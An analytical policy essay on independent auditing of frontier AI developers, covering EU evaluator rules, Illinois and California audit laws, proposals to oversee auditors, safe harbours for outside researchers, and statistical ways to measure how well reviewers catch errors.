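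To qualify, an evaluator must have expertise in the risk and experience of evaluating models, keep information secure, and agree to protect commercial secrets. None of these requirements concerns money, friendships or shared training. The Code does more to protect the evaluators' work. For example, developers may not store or analyse what evaluators type into a model, or the model's answers, without the evaluators' permission. The Code also suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, much longer than the few days some testers now get.

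interface, a European think tank, wanted outside assessments by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search. The Code comes close to that. But interface also wanted the EU's AI Office to run an accreditation scheme for assessors, and Appendix 3.5 doesn't create one.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter law, SB 315, which the Illinois governor signed on 6 July 2026. It covers companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have substantially complied with the law. The auditor must write a report that explains each deviation and recommends improvements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

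Illinois's independence test is mainly financial. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor must also be competent. An early critic complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, and amendments then clarified who could be one. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* lists Anthropic among those whose requests shaped the amendments. The article doesn't show which changes Anthropic asked for, but developers had a chance to influence the rules for their own auditors.

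Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* lets the developer choose the auditor and doesn't name anyone to license auditors. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties don't apply to an auditor who does careless work. Outsiders will also struggle to check an auditor's work, because the law exempts the unredacted report and the auditor's working papers from public-records requests when state officials hold them.

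Illinois requires audits but doesn't license the auditors. California took the opposite approach with SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It lets a state agency designate organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to use them. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. Auditors must register by 2029. The August version of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, would also have required each designated organisation to report annually to the agency and the legislature.

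The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to get an assessment every six months from an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce. The White House accord of September 2026 is much weaker because it is voluntary, so a company that dropped its auditor would break no law. Kalkar and colleagues describe the accord as an endorsement of self-regulation that could devalue independent verification.

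### Proposals for checking the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, calls for an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Auditors would choose their own criteria rather than merely confirm the ones a company had picked. Their conclusions would expire automatically when an important assumption stopped being true, for instance because the developer changed its monitoring system.

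The proposal is sensible but comes largely from insiders. Of its 48 authors, six work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, and four also helped write *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which has only eight authors. A group worried about insularity should ask someone else to review its plan for an auditor of auditors, even though people who do the work know best what auditors need and contributing didn't mean endorsing every claim. The paper also lists AI companies among those who should fund public analysis of audit quality, which could make the people checking the auditors depend on the companies too.

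Kalkar and colleagues would separate the roles further. One body would approve verification organisations for particular kinds of work, so an organisation qualified to assess classroom tutors could not automatically assess hacking ability. The body would also inspect some evaluations at random, some because they were especially important and some because they had attracted credible complaints. An organisation that reached unsupported conclusions would have to pay for a reanalysis, and one that failed seriously or repeatedly would temporarily get no new assignments. An arbitrator would settle disputes about access.

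This would reduce evaluators' dependence on developers but make them depend more on the approving body, which would judge their work and house the fund that pays them. Kalkar and colleagues would give the fund separate governance and independent oversight, but an evaluator might still hesitate to criticise the body's favourite method. Several of the institutions in the plan also don't exist yet. There are perhaps a dozen organisations to oversee, so the field could end up with nearly as many checkers as evaluators.

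They also warn that capture can involve more than money. If evaluators work mainly inside developers and look mainly for catastrophes, the developers may decide which questions are worthwhile even though the evaluators are formally independent. Everyday harms, such as an unfair system for screening job applicants, would get less attention. As an example, they cite a bill that Anthropic drafted, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage.

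The example is weaker than it looks, because Illinois and California already define catastrophic risk with almost the same numbers, and many people who have never worked for a developer also worry most about catastrophes. But the general warning is fair, because a reviewer who only checks whether an evaluator answered her question correctly won't notice if it was the wrong question. Reviewers should therefore be free to comment on the evaluation's scope.

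### Objections to outside review

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, accepts that outsiders bring specialised expertise and independent methods. It argues that they can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems much better. Internal teams do have that advantage, and Li's study of grant panels found that expertise can be worth some bias. This is a good reason for the developer to assign an outside reviewer a staff member who can answer her questions but has no say in her conclusions.

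Outsiders can also miss things because nobody gives them the evidence. When Michigan's state auditor examined an automated system at the state's unemployment agency, the agency failed to supply complete and timely records. It relied on an outside software company for its data. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want "insufficient evidence" to be an accepted finding. Otherwise a company could pass an assessment by withholding evidence that might make it fail.

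Another objection is that every extra reviewer might leak secrets. The danger is real, and even METR has had an access key stolen. Kalkar and colleagues suggest running security checks on reviewers, having them work in rooms or on computer systems that restrict copying, and revoking the approved status of anyone who mishandles information. They would also share results in tiers. The company and the oversight body would see everything, someone settling a dispute would see only the relevant parts, and the public would get a statement of the result and its limits.

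Many reviewers don't need the most sensitive material. A statistician checking whether 100 runs were enough doesn't need the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Before refusing access, a developer should have to say which document is too sensitive and whether a summary would do.

The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Suppose six developers each need ten auditors for three months a year. That is 15 person-years, or 60% of METR's listed technical staff, not counting the people needed to review the auditors. The EU's exemption for developers who can't find an evaluator may also discourage them from looking hard. But more people would qualify if each reviewer didn't have to understand the whole system. For example, a team could borrow a pharmacologist for two weeks to check one experiment. Kalkar and colleagues would also set aside grants for training and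 new entrants.

Outsiders also have interests. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, sponsored California's SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Two of the people behind the November paper run an initiative that develops the kind of real-world testing the paper recommends. An academic may gain more attention from discrediting a well-known evaluation than from confirming it. These interests don't make outsiders wrong, but outsiders should disclose them as an evaluator would. For an important assessment, using two reviewers whose interests would bias them in different directions is better than spending months looking for one who has none.

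### Legal protection for uninvited evaluators

Some outsiders test public models without an invitation. They are useful because the developer had no part in choosing them, but they may have to break the developer's terms of use to test its safeguards. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. These risks have led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who do honest research under agreed rules.

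A researcher needs a safe harbour that protects her from both lawsuits and bans. A ban may be the more likely punishment, but a court case would be expensive. A developer could offer both protections now by changing its terms of use. However, it can promise only to drop its own claims. Another company could still sue her if she damages its computers, and a prosecutor could still charge her.

Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours that depend on following established good practice and avoid a "liability gap", in which a careless test harms someone and the law leaves the victim with nobody to sue. The misconfigured cyber tests of 2026, which reached real companies, show that this could happen.

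Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would protect licensed verification organisations from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Under the bill as described, an organisation that carelessly misconfigured a test might owe its victims nothing. A graduate student who tricked a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer would get no protection without a licence, even if she harmed nobody. It would make more sense to protect people who take care, whether or not they have a licence.

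A short set of rules could work. A researcher uses her own accounts, doesn't touch other people's data, and stops once she has shown a flaw exists. She tells the developer and waits up to 90 days before publishing, or longer if the details would help someone cause serious harm. Someone outside the company decides whether she acted in good faith, because the developer could otherwise claim bad faith whenever a result was embarrassing.

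Employees who help evaluators may need protection too. A provision from the Illinois General Assembly protects staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the state, to federal authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the relevant authority. It doesn't list outside auditors or evaluators, so it might not protect an employee who told an auditor what she could safely tell the attorney general. That gap could make audits less thorough.

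### Measuring whether review works

The most direct way to test a reviewer is for someone to plant errors in a copy of a report or its data, keep a sealed list of them, and see how many the reviewer finds. Kalkar and colleagues point to forensic laboratories, which test their analysts' skills, and suggest hiding such tests in evaluators' routine work where possible. Reviewers should know that these tests happen occasionally, but not when. The person with the list must remove every planted error before anyone publishes or relies on the report.

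Suppose a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%, along with 21 real ones. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, there were about 21 / 0.7, or 30, real errors, and she missed about nine. Capture–recapture studies estimate animal populations the same way, using marked animals instead of planted errors. With only 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which would put the number of real errors between about 25 and 44.

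The types of error she finds matter as much as the total. If the 14 include nine out of ten arithmetic mistakes but only five out of ten conclusions that the evidence doesn't support, she is a good proofreader but a mediocre reviewer. Planted errors can also test for deference. Some reviewers can be given a flawed report with a famous evaluator's name on it, and others the same report with an unknown name. If they find 40% of the errors under the famous name and 70% under the unknown one, the famous name is making them less critical.

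The rate of disagreement is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Imagine a report with 200 claims, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the wrong claims and mistakenly objects to 5% of the sound ones will raise 12 good objections and nine bad ones. She disagrees with 10.5% of the claims, and 43% of her objections are mistaken, but she is still doing a useful job, and it would be wrong to judge her only by the nine bad objections.

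If a reviewer raises only two objections, either the report is unusually good or she didn't look very hard. Eighty would suggest that the report is terrible or that she misunderstood it. Disagreements about conclusions should also be counted separately from disagreements about reasoning. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, for example, would have very different totals for the two. Nobody should pay or praise reviewers for the number of objections they raise, because they can always find another trivial error.

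The last measure is the share of findings that changed a conclusion, which can only be calculated if someone keeps the draft from before the review. Suppose reviewers make 40 findings, the evaluators accept 12, and three of those change a conclusion, a share of 7.5%. That could be a good result if the original work was sound. But if a planted-error test shows that the reviewers are good at finding serious mistakes, and their findings still never change anything, the evaluators or the developer may be ignoring them. Beim described something similar at the New York Fed before the financial crisis.

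A changed conclusion also does little good if it arrives after the decision it was meant to inform. Each finding should therefore be listed with its date and the date on which the developer released the model or changed the safeguard. Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping unresolved problems visible in the assessment record, which makes them harder to drop unnoticed. In Illinois, developers will have to publish their auditors' recommendations every year, with some redactions allowed. By the second round of audits, readers will be able to count how many of the first year's recommendations were repeated.
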